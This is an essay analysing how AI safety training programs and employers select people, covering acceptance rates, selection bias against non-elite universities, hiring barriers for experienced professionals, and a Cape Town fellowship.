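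Some critics would prefer that the drive fail. The Harvard Salient's *Investigation*, an article in a conservative student magazine, describes EA's success at Harvard as a proof of concept for converting students nationwide. It is partisan and about EA groups, but it makes a fair point against people who only want broader recruitment. If a group's methods are bad, taking them to more campuses does more harm. This complaint doesn't fit the meetups well, though, because Alexander asked existing groups to keep any recruitment pitch under five minutes and warned new hosts against pushing too hard.

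### Good applicants who don't get in

A low acceptance rate doesn't show whether programs wrongly reject people from less famous universities. If 20 excellent people apply for one place, 19 will be rejected even if the selectors judge perfectly.

Kairos says that many of the new applications to SPAR, an online program open to the whole world, are weak, but that the number of strong ones has also risen. *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (Larkin, 2026) repeats an estimate from May that part-time remote programs accept close to 20% of applicants, but SPAR's own latest figures imply about 8%. An organizer at the University of Chicago, commenting on *Lessons from a year of university AI safety field building*, thought that even an impressive first-year student with no research experience now had a fairly low chance of getting in. SPAR therefore can't simply replace local groups, since many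 students without a group also lack the experience its mentors look for.

The supply of mentors is the obvious limit on SPAR's growth. In fall 2025, Kairos had 80 projects for 309 participants, or about four per project. At that ratio, 500 participants would need about 130 projects. Kairos plans to hire research managers to support newer and less experienced mentors. This is sensible, but it suggests that a larger SPAR will depend more on such mentors.

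Even careful selectors can also overlook able people. In the earlier example, students at two invented universities average 1.5 and 0.5 standard deviations above the general mean. Suppose a program gives applicants a noisy test, so the selector also considers how good students at each university usually are. The program accepts anyone whose estimated ability is at least 2. Two applicants, one from each university, both have a true ability of 3.

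| Typical error in the test | Score needed, elite applicant | Score needed, public applicant | Elite applicant's chance | Public applicant's chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 standard deviation | 2.5 | 3.5 | 69% | 31% |
| Half a standard deviation | 2.1 | 2.4 | 96% | 89% |

With the noisy test, the student from the public university is less than half as likely to be selected as an equally able student from the elite one. This happens even though the selector is unprejudiced and picks the best group available on the evidence. A better test removes most of the gap because the selector no longer needs to rely on the university's name. This matters in AI safety because MATS, one of the few programs to check, found that its applications only weakly predicted later performance.

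It is unclear whether any program weighs universities like this. SPAR could find out by hiding the university on a random half of its applications and comparing the acceptance rates. Its 6,000 applications a round would be more than enough for this test.

Recruiting quickly can also exclude people. *Setting up an AI Safety program in 5 days, from scratch* (keesbrinkmans, December 2, 2026) describes filling a two-week program in San Francisco for people who want to found AI safety organizations. The first two days of advertising brought five sign-ups, three of them spam. By the end of the week, the program had 30 participants and, for lack of places, had turned away some applicants the organizer considered top talent. A program that recruits this quickly will mostly get people who already follow the channels where it advertises and can get to California at short notice.

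### Experienced people meet the same barriers

Interviews published in 2026 suggest that recruitment at elite universities does not fully explain why talented people struggle to enter AI safety, because people with strong records who finished their education long ago also find it hard. The interviewers spoke to 18 experienced professionals trying to enter the field and to seven of its leaders and recruiters. Thirteen of the professionals, with an average of 15 years' experience in areas such as technology, policy, law and operations, called the move the most complicated career change they had ever attempted.

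One senior applicant went through eight stages in eight months for a job managing a small team. Another spent weeks on forms and tests, then found that the final interviewer hadn't seen them. At least three had left secure jobs to make the change while supporting families. Seven felt they couldn't keep trying, and five had started their own projects.

Employers have trouble assessing applicants. One organization got 670 applications for a single position. One interviewee reported reading each application for 30 seconds. At that rate, 670 applications take nearly six hours, and at five minutes each they take well over a working week. Some applicants had used AI to write résumés that they couldn't discuss on a call. One employer found that people with impressive backgrounds in operations did surprisingly badly in work trials, while someone with a less obvious background excelled.

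Under that pressure, selectors look for familiar signs. Five people on the hiring side described questions about applicants' values that really measured familiarity with the community: which events they had attended, which programs they had done, and whether they knew the vocabulary. Three organizations said they had trouble judging credentials from outside the community, and nine candidates didn't know which credentials counted. In response to the interviews, a public health worker with more than 20 years' experience said several people in AI safety had told them that former government employees were too rigid for the field.

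These interviews suggest that some candidates are held back because they don't know the people, events and habits of speech that selectors trust. A degree from a famous university may not remove this barrier, since the interviewers didn't report where anyone had studied and some interviewees may well have gone to Oxford or Stanford. The interviews don't show that the field rejects better people than it hires. Most of the professionals came forward after an earlier article about hiring problems, so they were probably more frustrated than average.

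A campus group teaches those things. A new group at Ohio State would therefore help its members, but partly by getting them past a filter that employers might do better to change. One interviewee suggested learning from the Presidential Management Fellowship, a former US government program. Graduates in any subject took one national assessment of basic skills, and every federal agency recognized the result. Those who passed could spend two paid years finding out whether the work suited them. AI safety has no single employer to run such a scheme, though Kairos hopes Talent Commons, its new database of applicants, will eventually support a shared application for research programs.

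### What people get after admission

There is little sign that programs officially give less support to participants from ordinary universities. In its autumn 2026 program, MATS offered every fellow travel and $8,000 a month for computing on top of the usual stipend, housing and meals. Larkin lists several other programs that pay for travel and visas, including ARENA in London and ERA in Cambridge, and notes that MATS sponsors visas for those who need them. This support matters most to people without savings or help from a nearby university.

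Programs could still differ in how much informal help they give each student, such as introductions. Kairos assumes that a few people will account for most of the impact, so it concentrates on roughly the top tenth of SPAR participants. If students from elite universities arrive with more research experience, they will probably be overrepresented in that tenth and get more introductions. Nobody outside Kairos can check this. The clearest inequality is between campus groups, and it begins before anyone applies to a program. Harvard's and MIT's groups have had far more money than others.

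Distance also matters. Participants in online programs don't get to meet employers informally in person. One of the experienced professionals said that multi-day, in-person work tests were hard for people who lived far away, because of travel, visas and time away from other commitments. Kairos's staff work remotely, but it pays senior staff up to $270,000 in the San Francisco Bay Area, compared with a top base salary of $195,000 elsewhere.

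One answer is to bring mentors to the students. In early 2026, AI Safety South Africa ran a three-month fellowship in Cape Town on cooperative AI, the study of how AI systems can work well with people and with each other. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close* lists eight mentors for the ten fellows, from Google DeepMind, MIT, Carnegie Mellon and elsewhere. The fellows also had research managers and career coaching, so on paper they got as much attention as fellows in Berkeley.

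But the program accepted only about one in 100 of its roughly 1,000 applicants, which made it harder to get into than MATS. Most of the fellows also came from outside Africa. The ten fellows represented eight countries, of which only South Africa and Sudan are African, so at most four fellows were from Africa. The organizers wanted both to train researchers and to build up a local center, and selecting the best applicants worldwide helps the training more than it helps Africa. Still, local staff gained experience running such a program, and more than 80 guests came to the closing event at the University of Cape Town. The Foundation funded the fellowship, so it isn't a neutral judge of its success. The program also provides little evidence yet about later careers, because it had only ten fellows and ended in April.

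### Whether talent should have to move

Most of these efforts assume that an overlooked person needs a route into the existing field. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026) describes a cycle across AI in which companies and research institutes cluster in a few countries and attract talent and money, which strengthens the cluster. A regional program could worsen this concentration if its best graduates leave for London or California. A donor who only wants more safety research may consider their leaving a success, even if a university loses people it hoped to keep as teachers.

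*Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (2025) instead proposes a well-funded AI safety institute in Africa with its own research, testing and training. The institute would work on risks as they appear in African countries and argue for African priorities abroad. It would give people a reason to stay, and in time it could produce the senior mentors that small groups lack. But it would cost far more than a fellowship for ten people and take years to build, so it is hard to justify to anyone who expects very powerful AI before 2030.

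The field may also be missing people because it recognizes too few kinds of work. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) argues that researchers at elite universities and major laboratories tend to prefer technical and quantitative methods, and that this preference pushes aside research with human participants. Cost reinforces the preference, since a computational paper can cost less than $1,000, while a careful study of how people interact with AI can cost hundreds of thousands. A sociologist at Howard could found a campus group, join SPAR and learn the field's vocabulary, and still find few mentors able to supervise her.
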